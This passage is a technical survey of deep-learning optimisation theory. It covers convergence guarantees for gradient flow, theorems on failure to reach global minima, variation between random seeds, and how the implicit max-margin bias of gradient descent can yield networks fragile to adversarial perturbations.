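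Theorists describe a network with infinitely many units by the distribution of its units' weights. The network's output is linear in this distribution, so a loss that is convex in the output is also convex in the distribution. This convexity does not guarantee that gradient flow reaches the lowest loss, because gradient flow can change the distribution only by moving each unit's weights continuously.

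*On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, 2026) proves that if the flow converges, its limit is a global minimum. To see why, suppose the distribution of chains were settling at the saddle, with every weight approaching zero and the error staying near 1. Each sum aᵢ + bᵢ would then grow exponentially unless it was exactly zero. The starting distribution covers the whole plane, so nearly all pairs have a nonzero sum and would move away from the saddle. Petit and colleagues show that similar escape regions exist around every limit that isn't a global minimum.

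The theorem covers two-layer networks with several common smooth activations, such as GELU, and a single attention layer with infinitely many heads. But it assumes that the flow converges, and it doesn't give a convergence rate or a finite width at which the conclusion holds.

### A convex version of two-layer training

Another approach is to rewrite the training problem as a convex one. A hidden ReLU unit is on for some training examples and off for the rest. Once this pattern is fixed, the unit's output on the training data is linear in its weights. Pilanci and Ergen's reformulation lists every pattern that a unit could produce, gives each pattern its own weights, and constrains those weights to be consistent with it. A penalty on large weights limits how many patterns the solution uses. The resulting problem is convex, and its solution converts back into a two-layer network with the lowest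 penalised loss.

The computation needed grows with the number of on-off patterns. Each unit divides the data points with a flat boundary, so 1,000 points allow up to about a million patterns in a plane and about 5 × 10²³ in ten dimensions. Froese and Hertrich note that the method takes polynomial time only when the input dimension is fixed, and that it may need as many hidden units as training examples. The method is therefore consistent with their proof that training small networks is NP-hard. It gives no guarantee for gradient descent, because a different algorithm solves the convex problem.

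### Newer theorems for general networks

Recent work tries to relax the width requirements or cover the networks that engineers use. Jakhmola's theorem states that gradient flow makes the squared loss fall exponentially, for almost every starting point and almost every set of inputs. It requires only that the network have at least as many weights as the number of examples times the number of outputs. For CIFAR-10 that minimum is 500,000, and a ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. For ImageNet it is over a billion, far more than the 25 million or so in a ResNet-50.

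This guarantee is weaker than it appears because its rate is the smallest eigenvalue of G over a finite training period, which may shrink towards zero as the period grows. The two-weight chain, started at (1, −0.999), passes close to the saddle, where G falls to about 0.002. At that rate the error would take about 350 units of time to halve, but the run fits its target in fewer than 10.

Having as many weights as training examples also doesn't guarantee by itself that a network can fit them. The chain has two weights, but its outputs for inputs of 1 and 2 are always ab and 2ab, so it can never output 1 for both. Its G has a zero eigenvalue at every setting of the weights. Putting a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero, between the two weights doesn't change this for positive inputs.

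Jakhmola extends the theorem to ReLU by letting the leak go to zero, but the rate can then go to zero too. For example, if a ReLU follows each weight in the two-weight chain, training never lowers the loss for three in four random starts.

Wang's theorem shows that ordinary gradient descent with finite steps comes close to a stationary point from almost every initialisation. The result covers sufficiently wide transformers, and the learning rates it allows do not have to shrink as the widest layers grow. It requires analytic functions, which include GELU and softmax but not ReLU.

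In a separate theorem in the same paper, Wang proves that any stationary point outside a certain set of weights with zero volume is a global minimum. The gradient of the squared loss is the sum of the gradients of the network's outputs, each multiplied by the corresponding error. If these output gradients are linearly independent, the sum can be zero only when every error is zero. Wang shows that independence fails only on the zero-volume set.

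Even together, the two theorems don't prove that training arrives at a global minimum. A run can converge to a point in the exceptional set while staying outside the set at every step. The two-weight chain does this when it starts from (1, −1). The saddle is the only point where G is zero, and the run keeps approaching it without reaching it.

Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, add random noise to the gradient flow, along with a penalty on large weights. They prove a bound on the expected loss of the form

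expected loss at time t ≤ (starting loss − floor) · e^(−ct) + floor

where c is positive and the floor depends on the amount of noise. Less noise can lower the floor, but the proof then needs a wider network. Up to logarithmic factors, the required width is at least about n² when the inputs are well spread out, or about 2.5 billion for 50,000 examples.

Their proof uses a fact from statistical physics to limit how far the distribution of the weights can drift from the starting distribution, without confining the weights to a small region around the start. So if G is well behaved for all but a tiny fraction of random starts, it stays well behaved with high probability during training. In their experiments, the gradients of the network's outputs changed during training, which suggests that the proof does not depend on frozen features. The theorem requires smooth activations and the squared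 loss. For networks with one hidden layer, they also prove that the loss reaches zero if the noise is eventually removed.

### When training misses every global minimum

Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2025) proved an apparently opposite result in *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning*. It applies to fully connected ReLU networks trained with the squared loss from random starting weights. As the networks grow wider or deeper, the probability that the loss always stays above its lowest possible value tends to one. The theorem covers stochastic gradient descent, Adam, AMSGrad and several other methods, with any learning rates.

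The proof for wide networks relies on units that are inactive from the start. If a unit in the first hidden layer computes a negative value before its ReLU for every possible input, its gradients are zero and none of these training methods can change its weights. For example, a unit with one input x between 0 and 1 computes ReLU(wx + b), which is zero for every x if both b and w + b are negative. If w and b are independent standard normal numbers, this happens with probability 3/8. A layer of 10 such units has at least three inactive units 79% of the time, and a layer of 20 does 99.3% of the time.

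Three inactive units are enough to make the result worse than the best possible. Three working units could produce the function

ReLU(t + 1) − 2 · ReLU(t) + ReLU(t − 1)

which is 1 at t = 0 and zero whenever t is above 1 or below −1. A narrow enough version of this bump can change the network's answer on one training example and leave all the others alone. If the network makes an error on any example, adding a bump there would reduce the loss. A network with three inactive units therefore cannot reach the lowest loss, unless that loss is zero.

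This exception reconciles the theorem with the positive results. Do and colleagues assume that even the best network of the given size cannot fit the data exactly. Since a two-layer network with as many hidden units as examples can fit any set of distinct inputs, this condition holds only if the training set keeps growing with the width. The neural-tangent-kernel proofs assume networks large enough to fit the data exactly, where inactive units do no harm because the remaining units suffice. *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (2017) gives an early example of this difference, showing that on the same kind of data, stochastic gradient descent probably gets stuck in a local minimum with a small ReLU network but probably reaches a global minimum with a large one.

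The limit in the theorem of Do and colleagues may also be approached only at very large widths. If a unit takes 3,072 inputs between 0 and 1, as for a CIFAR-10 image, and its weights and bias are standard normal, the probability that it is off for every possible image is below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. No real layer is wide enough to make three such units likely. A unit that is off only for the training images is equally stuck, but is much more likely because real images resemble each other.

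A sequel, *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Do, Jentzen and Riekert, 2025), extends the result to the population risk, to more loss functions and to any activation that is flat over some interval. It also drops the assumption that the network cannot represent the target, which it describes as hard to check for a particular problem, and requires only that the average label depend on the input. The proof considers initialisations at which an entire hidden layer is inactive, so the network gives the same output for every input, however long it trains.

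The conclusion is weaker in return, because for a given network the sequel proves only that this failure has some positive probability, which may be tiny. The probability approaches one only for extremely deep networks. If every layer has 10 units, the chance that all 110 of a layer's weights and biases are negative, which is enough to make it inactive, is 2⁻¹¹⁰, so a network would need about 10³³ layers to be likely to contain such a layer.

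Neither theorem rules out reaching a loss very close to the best. Do, Hannibal and Jentzen stress that their result doesn't mean training fails. Any proof that training succeeds in the cases they cover would have to show that it reaches a nearly optimal loss.

### Perfect training accuracy with poor test accuracy

Reaching a global minimum of the training loss does not guarantee that a network will do well on new images. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) made several copies of each training image, blacked out random pixels, gave every copy a random label, and trained a network until it had memorised these labels. They then continued training the same network on the original images with the correct labels. The resulting networks fitted every training label but did poorly on new images.

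For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, both this start and an ordinary random start led to 100% training accuracy. The table gives the test accuracies, including those for runs that added common training techniques:

| Training method | Random start | Start from memorised random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain stochastic gradient descent | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With a penalty on large weights | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
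| With random crops and flips of the images | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With crops, flips and the penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% |

On CIFAR-100, the bad start reduced test accuracy by up to 40 percentage points. The experiment shows that networks can fit their training data perfectly and still differ widely in accuracy on new data. However, 100% training accuracy is not a global minimum of cross-entropy, which can keep falling as the network becomes more confident.

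The distance the weights moved explains part of the result. From the bad start, plain stochastic gradient descent moved them by only about 20% of their overall size, compared with about 95% from a random start. It changed them just enough to fit the correct labels and kept much of the complicated function the network had learned while memorising the wrong ones. Crops, flips, the penalty and momentum all moved the weights much further from the bad start.

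Liu and colleagues also trained a small network to distinguish two well-separated clusters of points in a plane. When training started from random weights, the network's boundary ran almost midway between the clusters. When they first trained the network to memorise random labels and then trained it on the correct ones, the boundary was contorted and passed close to many points. Both networks classified every training point correctly, but much smaller changes to those points could make the second network misclassify them.

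Nobody would choose such a start in practice, and Liu and colleagues note that ordinary random starts usually lead to similar test accuracies. This could be because most perfect fits are good ones, or because gradient descent tends to select good ones. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) examines these possibilities in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network that reconstructs a table of numbers from a few measurements. It analyses a procedure that draws random weights until some fit the measurements. As the model becomes wider, the weights found this way predict new measurements no better than weights drawn without looking at the data, whereas gradient descent is known to do well. As the model becomes deeper, however, their predictions improve until they are essentially perfect. Even in this simple model, whether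 a typical perfect fit is a good one depends on the network's width and depth.

### Identical runs with different seeds

Ordinary training also includes random choices. A number called the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed usually reach nearly the same accuracy on test data from the same source as the training data.

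McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed that this similarity can hide large differences. They trained BERT, a pretrained language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the examples. On new sentences of the same kind, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two runs gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

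The researchers then used sentence pairs to test whether the models took the shortcut of assuming that one sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. For instance, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% across runs. Guessing would score 50%, so some runs produced models that relied almost entirely on the shortcut, while others produced models that partly used word order.

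The runs seem to have ended in different regions of the loss surface. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 models, which found that the models relying on the shortcut and the models using grammar lie in separate basins. Both strategies work about equally well on the training data, so the data do not determine which basin a run enters.

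D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the original source but behave differently elsewhere. They found examples in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and genomics. Collecting more test data from the original source would not reveal the differences, because the networks perform equally well on it.

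Some differences between seeds come from the test set and not from the networks. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) examined 1,000 runs of BERT on paraphrase recognition. Test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points across runs, but the estimate for an unlimited test set was only 0.21, so most of the apparently better runs had been lucky with the particular test examples. For a larger version of BERT, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so almost all of that variation came from the networks. Luck with test examples cannot explain a range from 0.0% to 66.2% either.

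### Seeds in newer language models

Average results from pretraining, the long initial phase in which a language model learns to predict text, vary fairly little from run to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of only about 0.008 across random seeds in the loss of a model with 300 million weights. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a model with 3 billion weights had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of tasks. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of models with 14 million to 410 million weights and found that training mostly followed the same course, though a few seeds were outliers.

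Models with similar averages can still make different predictions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much models with different seeds disagree about the next token. The models first became more alike, then diverged sharply, and later slowly became more alike again. Larger models returned to agreement faster, while the smaller ones never regained their earlier agreement. The models also agreed more on common words than on rare ones.

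Individual abilities can depend even more strongly on the seed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many small models to add numbers and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen. At many model sizes, the scores fell into a high group and a low group with few in between, so an average would describe hardly any of the runs. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found a possible cause in models trained with ten seeds per size. An ability appeared suddenly when a model learned to attend to the earlier words that the task required, and when this happened varied randomly.

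Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a narrower task, often varies more than pretraining. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 12.83 across five seeds on COPA, a test of cause and effect, or a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found differences between seeds of about twice the usual 3.4-point margin of error for its 1,000-question test. A researcher who compared two training methods with one run each could easily mistake such a difference for an improvement.

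The pattern that McCoy and colleagues found also appears in recent speech models. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) trained a model to transcribe speech with six different seeds. On recordings from the same source as the training data, the error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of volunteer recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points. All the runs began from the same weights, and four runs without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, suggested that the order of the examples was the main cause. A larger model, with 8 billion weights, showed a smaller effect, with differences of 0.06 and 2.66 points across three seeds.

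*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found that robustness also varied greatly between networks that differed only in their seed. It measured certified robustness, the share of test inputs for which a proof rules out any harmful change within the budget. Training many networks and keeping the most robust one helps only if its advantage carries over to new inputs. The advantage did carry over for handwritten digits, where the networks' scores on two test sets had a correlation of at least 96.6%. For photographs of frost on Mars, the correlation was weak, so a network that scored well on one set of photographs could have an ordinary score on another.

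## Does gradient descent choose fragile networks when robust ones exist?

The random seed affects which network a training run returns, but some tendencies of training hold for every seed. Researchers call such a tendency an implicit bias, because nobody writes it into the loss. Vardi (2022) explains in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that many researchers see it as a main reason why networks with far more weights than examples still do well on new data. But on some data, the same bias leads to a fragile network even though a robust one would fit equally well.

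### Fitting the data with the smallest weights

For a linear classifier with score w · x and label y of +1 or −1, cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^(−y(w·x))), also called the logistic loss. Once w classifies every training example correctly, making w longer always lowers this loss, so w grows without bound and only its direction can converge.

As the scores grow, the examples with the lowest scores dominate the gradient. An example with a score of 10 counts about 22,000 times as much as one with a score of 20. Gradient flow converges to the direction of the shortest w that gives every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

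For a linear classifier, this is also the most robust direction under the ℓ2 norm, because the distance from an example to the boundary is its score divided by the length of w. Suppose the only example is (3, 4), with label +1. The weights (1/3, 0) and (0.12, 0.16) both give it a score of 1, but their lengths are 0.33 and 0.2, so the example is 3 from the boundary with the first weights and 5 with the second. Gradient flow moves towards the direction of (0.12, 0.16).

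A similar theorem holds for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number α multiplies the output by a fixed power of α. Doubling every weight of a two-layer ReLU network, for example, multiplies its scores by four and leaves its answers unchanged. Suppose gradient flow on a homogeneous ReLU network, under the logistic loss, reaches a loss low enough that every training example is correct. Lyu and Li, and later Ji and Telgarsky, proved that the loss then goes to zero, the weights grow without limit, and their direction converges to a KKT point of this problem:

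minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ · f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example i

Here θ is the list of all the network's weights and biases, a bias being a constant that a unit adds to its weighted input. A KKT (Karush–Kuhn–Tucker) point satisfies the first-order conditions that any solution must satisfy, much as any minimum must have zero gradient. Vardi notes that it need not be even a local optimum. The main condition is

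θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)

where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the weights. Each λᵢ is zero or positive, and it can be positive only for examples whose score is exactly 1 on the correct side. As in the linear case, only the examples with the lowest scores determine the result.

Fitting the data with the smallest weights is the same as maximising the weight-space margin, which is the lowest score after scaling θ to length 1. The robustness margin instead measures a distance between inputs. In the two-weight chain, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function and so are equally robust, but (10, 0.1) is about seven times as long.

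### A larger margin with less robustness

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) shows with a construction that the two margins can even move in opposite directions. Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, each with d = 10,000 input values. Example i has the value √d = 100 in position i and zero everywhere else. Half the examples are labelled +1 and half −1.

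A robust network for these data has one hidden unit per example. Unit i gives input value i a weight of 0.02, adds a bias of −1, and applies a ReLU. Its output counts toward the label of example i. On its own example the unit outputs 0.02 × 100 − 1 = 1, and on every other example the ReLU receives −1 and outputs 0. To switch the right unit off or a wrong unit on, an attacker must change a single input value by at least 50. The network therefore withstands every change shorter than 50.

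With each weight reduced to 0.01 and the biases removed, the network still gives every example a score of 1 on the correct side. But each unit's input is now exactly zero on every example but its own, so any increase turns it on. An attacker can flip a positive example by adding 0.04 to each of the 5,000 positions that belong to negative examples. Each negative unit then outputs only 0.0004, but together they lower the score by 2, from 1 to −1. The change has a length of 2√2, or about 2.8.

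Without biases, the units no longer distinguish between examples with the same label, so merging them into one unit per label saves even more weight. The table compares the three networks, after rescaling each unit's incoming and outgoing weights to make the total as small as possible without altering the function:

| Network | Sum of squared weights and biases | Shortest change that brings a score to zero |
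|---|---|---|
| One unit per example, with biases | 20,004 | 50 |
| One unit per example, no biases | 200 | 1.4 |
| One unit per label, no biases | 2.8 | 1.0 |

The biases protect the robust network by keeping each unit off for other examples, but they make up half of its total, so a tendency towards small weights works against this protection.

### One change that fools every example

Vardi and colleagues proved that this happens in general for two-layer ReLU networks when the training examples are nearly at right angles to each other. Suppose there are m examples of length √d, and no dot product between two of them exceeds cd in size, for some c below 1. A network with one unit per example can then withstand every change up to length

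(1 − c)√d/4

Each unit's input is 1 on its own example and at most −1 on the others, and a change of this length shifts that input by at most ½. With d = 10,000 and c = 0.1, the network withstands any change of length up to 22.5, while the network's inputs have length 100.

Gradient flow does not find this network. Let p be the largest dot product, in size, between two different examples. If m is at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)) and neither label is rare, a single change of length at most of order √(d/m) fools every KKT point on every training example. The change is a multiple of

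u = Σ yᵢxᵢ

the sum of the positive examples minus the sum of the negative ones. Subtracting it turns positive examples negative, and adding it turns negative examples positive.

To see why, call a hidden unit positive if its output raises the score and negative if its output lowers it. The proof for a positive example has four steps:

1. By the KKT conditions, each unit's weights are a weighted sum of training examples. Positive examples enter a positive unit's weights with a plus sign and negative examples with a minus sign. In a negative unit the signs are reversed.
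2. Each example in that sum has a dot product with u of d in size, plus or minus at most mp from the other examples. The limit on m keeps mp below d/3, so the d always wins. Moving against u therefore never raises a positive unit's input or lowers a negative unit's input.
3. The same conditions force every training example to have a score of exactly 1 on the correct side, so the score has only a short way to fall.
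4. Some negative units may be off at first. The KKT conditions limit how far below zero their inputs can be, so a short move brings them all to zero. Beyond that point, every further increase in their inputs lowers the score.

Together, the negative units must give every negative example a score of −1, so their weights contain a contribution from each one. Moving against u activates all these contributions at once, so a multiple of u of order 1/m is enough. Since u is a sum of m nearly perpendicular vectors of length √d, its length is about √(md), and the length of the move is therefore of order √(d/m).

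With d = 10,000 and exactly perpendicular examples, √(d/m) is 10 for 100 examples and 2 for 2,500, ignoring a constant factor. The one-unit-per-example network withstands changes up to at least 25 in both cases. More examples make the trained network more fragile here because more contributions add up along the same direction.

The theorem holds for any width and any starting weights from which gradient flow fits the data. The direction u depends only on the training set, so the same change fools other networks trained on that set. This may be another reason why adversarial examples transfer, besides fragile features in the data.

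The limit on m is severe. In 10,000 dimensions, it is 3,333 for exactly perpendicular examples but only about a dozen for random points on a sphere, because their dot products are around √d = 100 and the largest grows with the number of pairs. For 12 examples, √(d/m) is 29, and the constant factor could remove most of the difference between 29 and 100. The result for random points is therefore of little use except in much higher dimensions. CIFAR-10 is far outside the theorem's range because it has many more training images than values per image.

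Vardi and colleagues also tested larger training sets. They drew random points in d dimensions, with d from 100 to 1,000, used up to d^1.5 examples (about 32,000 for d = 1,000), and trained two-layer networks until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰. A single change along u, much shorter than √d, still flipped the classification of every example whose score was within 10% of the lowest. Those examples made up at least 92% of the training set in the runs with more examples than the theorem allows. The results were almost the same for widths from 100 to 8,000 units.

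### Accurate on new data and still fragile

The theorem covers only training examples, and a network might be fragile just because it memorised them. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) removed this limitation in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* by studying data that form k clusters. Each cluster has one label and a centre of length √d, and its points scatter around the centre with Gaussian noise. The centres are nearly perpendicular to one another.

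"The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias" proves that, with high probability, every KKT point classifies new data accurately, even if the network has far more weights than training examples. The training set needs only about k examples, up to logarithmic factors. But the same conditions that prevent harmful overfitting also make these networks fragile, because a single change much shorter than √d can flip their answers on new data. This happens even though a two-layer network that withstands changes of order √d exists.

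The data can include many more examples than dimensions, since only the cluster centres have to be nearly perpendicular. But the theorem still requires a very large number of dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, its conditions allow at most 26 exactly perpendicular clusters if the noise in each value has a standard deviation of 0.01. If the standard deviation is 1, even two clusters require about 1.4 million dimensions.

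*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) derives the form of the fragile network on similar data with exactly perpendicular centres. When ordinary gradient descent trains a two-layer ReLU network from small random weights, every positive unit ends up pointing towards the average of the positive centres and every negative unit towards the average of the negative ones, while the biases stay small. This is the one-unit-per-label network from the table, with clusters in place of single examples.

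When the clusters divide equally between the labels, averaging makes the network vulnerable to changes of length √(d/k). At a positive cluster's centre, the positive sum contributes 1 to the score and the negative sum contributes 0. An attack moves the input by √d/k along each centre's direction, away from positive centres and towards negative ones. Each of these k moves lowers the score by 1/k, so together they reduce it from 1 to 0. Their combined length is √k · √d/k = √(d/k). In 10,000 dimensions, this length is about 32 for 10 clusters and 10 for 100 clusters. A classifier that picked the nearest centre would withstand changes of up to about 71, half the distance between two centres.

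The theorem of Li and colleagues covers a finite number of steps, so it does not depend on training reaching its limit. But it fixes the second layer's weights and requires the input dimension d to be at least of order k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. For 10 clusters, that is 10 billion. Their experiment with 10 artificial clusters in only 3,072 dimensions showed the same averaging, which suggests that the proof method requires such a large d, rather than the averaging itself.

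The most accurate classifier for these data picks the label of the nearest centre and is also very robust, unlike in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, where the most accurate classifier is fragile. Standard training doesn't find this robust classifier because a network that averages the centres can classify the data practically as well.

### Training with finer labels

Training the network on cluster labels removes the reason to average. Li and colleagues trained a network to predict each example's cluster, then added up the cluster probabilities belonging to each of the two original labels. They proved that each unit then learns a single centre and that the resulting two-label classifier withstands changes of order √d.

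A network can fit the finer labels and still be fragile. Li and colleagues also constructed a network that identifies nearly every cluster correctly with almost no loss, but it mixes each cluster centre with the others of the same label and is as fragile as the averaging network. Gradient descent does not converge to this network, so in this case its implicit bias helps to produce the robust one.

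They tested the remedy with ResNet-18 networks on two-label versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The MNIST task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the CIFAR-10 task was to tell the first five classes from the last five. Some networks trained on the two labels, while others trained on the original ten classes and had their scores combined afterwards. Under gradient attacks with ℓ2 budgets, the networks trained on ten classes had higher robust accuracy on both datasets as the budget grew.

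In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment, they retrained only the last layers of an existing ResNet-18. When the ten classes were grouped under two labels, the weights pointed about equally towards the average features of all five classes in their group. With ten labels, the weights pointed mostly towards one class. This matches the theory, but finer labels are a limited remedy in practice, since the CIFAR-10 network of Zhang and colleagues was also trained on ten classes and scored 0.0% under AutoAttack.

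### Changing the activation

The averaging depends on the ReLU as well as on gradient descent. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) explains it using the start of training, when the weights are small and mainly change direction. A ReLU has the same slope wherever it is active, so all the positive examples that activate a positive unit pull on it equally, and the unit turns towards their average.

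They proposed a polynomial ReLU, whose output is

ReLU(w · x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1)

For an input of length 1, this is the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by the cosine of the angle between w and x, raised to the power p − 1. With p = 3, an input at 60 degrees to the weights produces a quarter of the ReLU's output. Examples close to a unit's current direction therefore influence its updates more strongly, and the unit tends to align with one cluster.

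The power also weakens attacks that spread their effect over many units. Suppose there are 100 clusters with centres of length 1, and half the clusters are positive. A change of length 0.1 that moves the input by 0.01 along each centre's direction reduces the averaging network's score to zero. In a network with one unit per cluster and p = 3, the correct unit's output falls from 1 to 0.97, while the 50 wrong units together produce 50 × 0.01³ = 0.00005.

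In 2024 Min and Vidal proved that this one-unit-per-cluster classifier is robust, but only conjectured that training would find it. They proved that it does in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (2025). With p above 2, gradient flow without adversarial examples reaches a classifier that withstands changes of almost √2/2, or 0.71, times the length of the centres. No classifier can do much better, because clusters from opposite classes are only about twice that distance apart. The proof requires tight clusters of equal size, small starting weights and the squared loss.

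They also simulated 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions. A two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer ReLU network and a network with tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation, were all fragile, so neither extra depth nor a smooth activation was enough to make the network robust. The polynomial ReLU with p = 3 came close to the best possible robustness.

Min and Vidal also trained two-layer networks on real images, to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. Raising the power p made the networks more robust to ℓ∞ attacks and slightly more accurate on clean images. The units did not learn individual digits, so the gain does not seem to come from learning each cluster separately. The networks' hidden outputs were more varied, and Min and Vidal suspect that this explains the extra robustness. If p is too large, the outputs and gradients shrink to almost nothing and training stalls.

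### Slow progress towards a robust boundary

With only one example per label there is nothing to average, and gradient descent does aim for the most robust network. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied two training points on a line, −1 with label −1 and +1 with label +1. Their network has two hidden ReLU units:

f(x) = ReLU(w₁x + b₁) − ReLU(w₂x + b₂)

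The most robust boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from both points. Gradient flow and gradient descent both provably converge to it once the loss is low enough. But with gradient descent, for almost all starting weights, the boundary's distance from 0 shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps. If the distance were exactly 1/ln t, reducing it to 0.1 would take about 22,000 steps, and reducing it to 0.05 about 485 million.

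Once each unit responds to only one of the points, the boundary is at

x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂)

The difference between the biases settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights and is almost never zero. The boundary can therefore approach 0 only if the weights in the denominator grow. They grow ever more slowly because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the scores rise, so after t steps the scores are only about ln t.

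For example, suppose w₁ starts at 2.9, w₂ at −0.3 and both biases at 0. With the exponential loss that Smorodinsky and colleagues use and a step size of 0.1, their update rules give:

| Steps | Boundary |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 |
| 100 | 0.189 |
| 1,000 | 0.194 |
| 10,000 | 0.152 |
| 1 million | 0.099 |
| 1 billion | 0.065 |

The boundary starts in the best possible place because both biases are zero. Training then moves it away within 100 steps and takes an extremely long time to bring it back. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove that this happens with constant probability from a standard random initialisation.

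They also ran 10,000 simulations from random starts, of which 2,368 reached a low loss. In more than 10% of these successful runs, the constant difference between the biases was at least 1. Bringing the boundary within 0.01 of the best position would require a denominator of about 100, which would take roughly 10⁴³ steps to reach. Enlarging the steps as the loss falls can speed this up in linear models, but Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that in a ReLU network, such large steps can overshoot or switch units off permanently.

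This slow rate also makes it less certain that the negative theorems describe real training. The results of Vardi and colleagues and of Frei and colleagues concern the limit, but practical runs stop long before it. Vardi notes that in some simple linear networks, the size of the starting weights still determines the solution when training stops at a loss of 10⁻¹⁰. The finite-time proof of feature averaging is therefore more relevant to practice, although it assumes small starting weights.

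### Adam and Muon

The KKT theorem measures the size of the weights by their ℓ2 length because gradient descent takes the steepest step of a given ℓ2 length. Other optimisers measure steps differently. When gradients change slowly, Adam's divisor makes nearly every weight move by the same amount. Muon, a newer method for training large models, changes each weight matrix equally in all the directions present in the gradient.

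Gronich and Vardi (2026) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* that this changes the margin. With Adam, the weights converge in direction to a KKT point of the problem of fitting the data with the smallest ℓ∞ norm, the size of the largest weight. With Muon, the norm is instead the largest spectral norm of any weight matrix, where the spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen an input.

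A smaller ℓ∞ norm on the weights does not mean more robustness to ℓ∞ changes in the input. For the single example (3, 4), Adam would head towards equal weights, (1/7, 1/7), and gradient descent towards (0.12, 0.16). Adam's classifier withstands larger ℓ1 changes (up to 7 instead of 6.25) but smaller ℓ∞ changes (3.50 instead of 3.57). So even for a linear classifier, whether changing the optimiser improves robustness depends on the norm used to measure input changes.

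The theorem assumes that the learning rate decays, the steps are infinitely small, and the direction of the weights converges. It also leaves out the small constant that Adam normally adds to its divisor to avoid dividing by zero. An earlier analysis that kept this constant found a bias towards the ℓ2 margin instead, because the gradients eventually become smaller than the constant. Gronich and Vardi argue that practical training runs rarely last long enough for this to happen.

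The theorem covers ordinary ReLU networks only under a further assumption about their gradients. Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks on 2,048 MNIST digits, using both the ReLU and its square. The assumption seemed to fail in these experiments, but the predicted pattern still appeared. Gradient descent reached the largest ℓ2 margin, Muon the largest spectral margin, and Adam a large ℓ∞ margin, second only to a simpler method that uses just the signs of the averaged gradients.

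Gronich and Vardi leave open the effect on adversarial robustness. The fragility proof of Vardi and colleagues does not apply directly, because it depends on each unit's weights being a weighted sum of training examples. This property follows from the ℓ2 norm and need not hold for the other norms.

### How much applies to deep networks

The KKT theorem for gradient flow covers deep ReLU networks, including convolutional ones, if they have no skip connections and no biases after the first layer. It therefore doesn't cover ResNets or transformers, which use skip connections to add a layer's input to its output. In 2022, Vardi described the implicit bias of such non-homogeneous networks as poorly understood, and Gronich and Vardi cite later results for only certain kinds of them.

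Even where the KKT theorem applies to a deep network, it doesn't show that the network is fragile. The proofs of fragility use explicit formulas for the weights of two-layer networks and assume nearly perpendicular examples or clusters. Photographs of cats and dogs share backgrounds, colours and shapes, so their pixel values don't form such clusters. The features in a trained network's last layers may come closer to forming them, and Li and colleagues measured averaging in those features in a ResNet-18.

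The evidence for deep networks is therefore experimental. The four-layer simulation of Min and Vidal and the ResNet-18 comparisons of Li and colleagues agree with the theory, but neither isolates margin maximisation as the cause. Training on ten classes instead of two also changes the loss and gives the network more information about every image. Either change could improve robustness even if the bias of gradient descent stayed the same.

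## What happens when robustness is put into the training objective?

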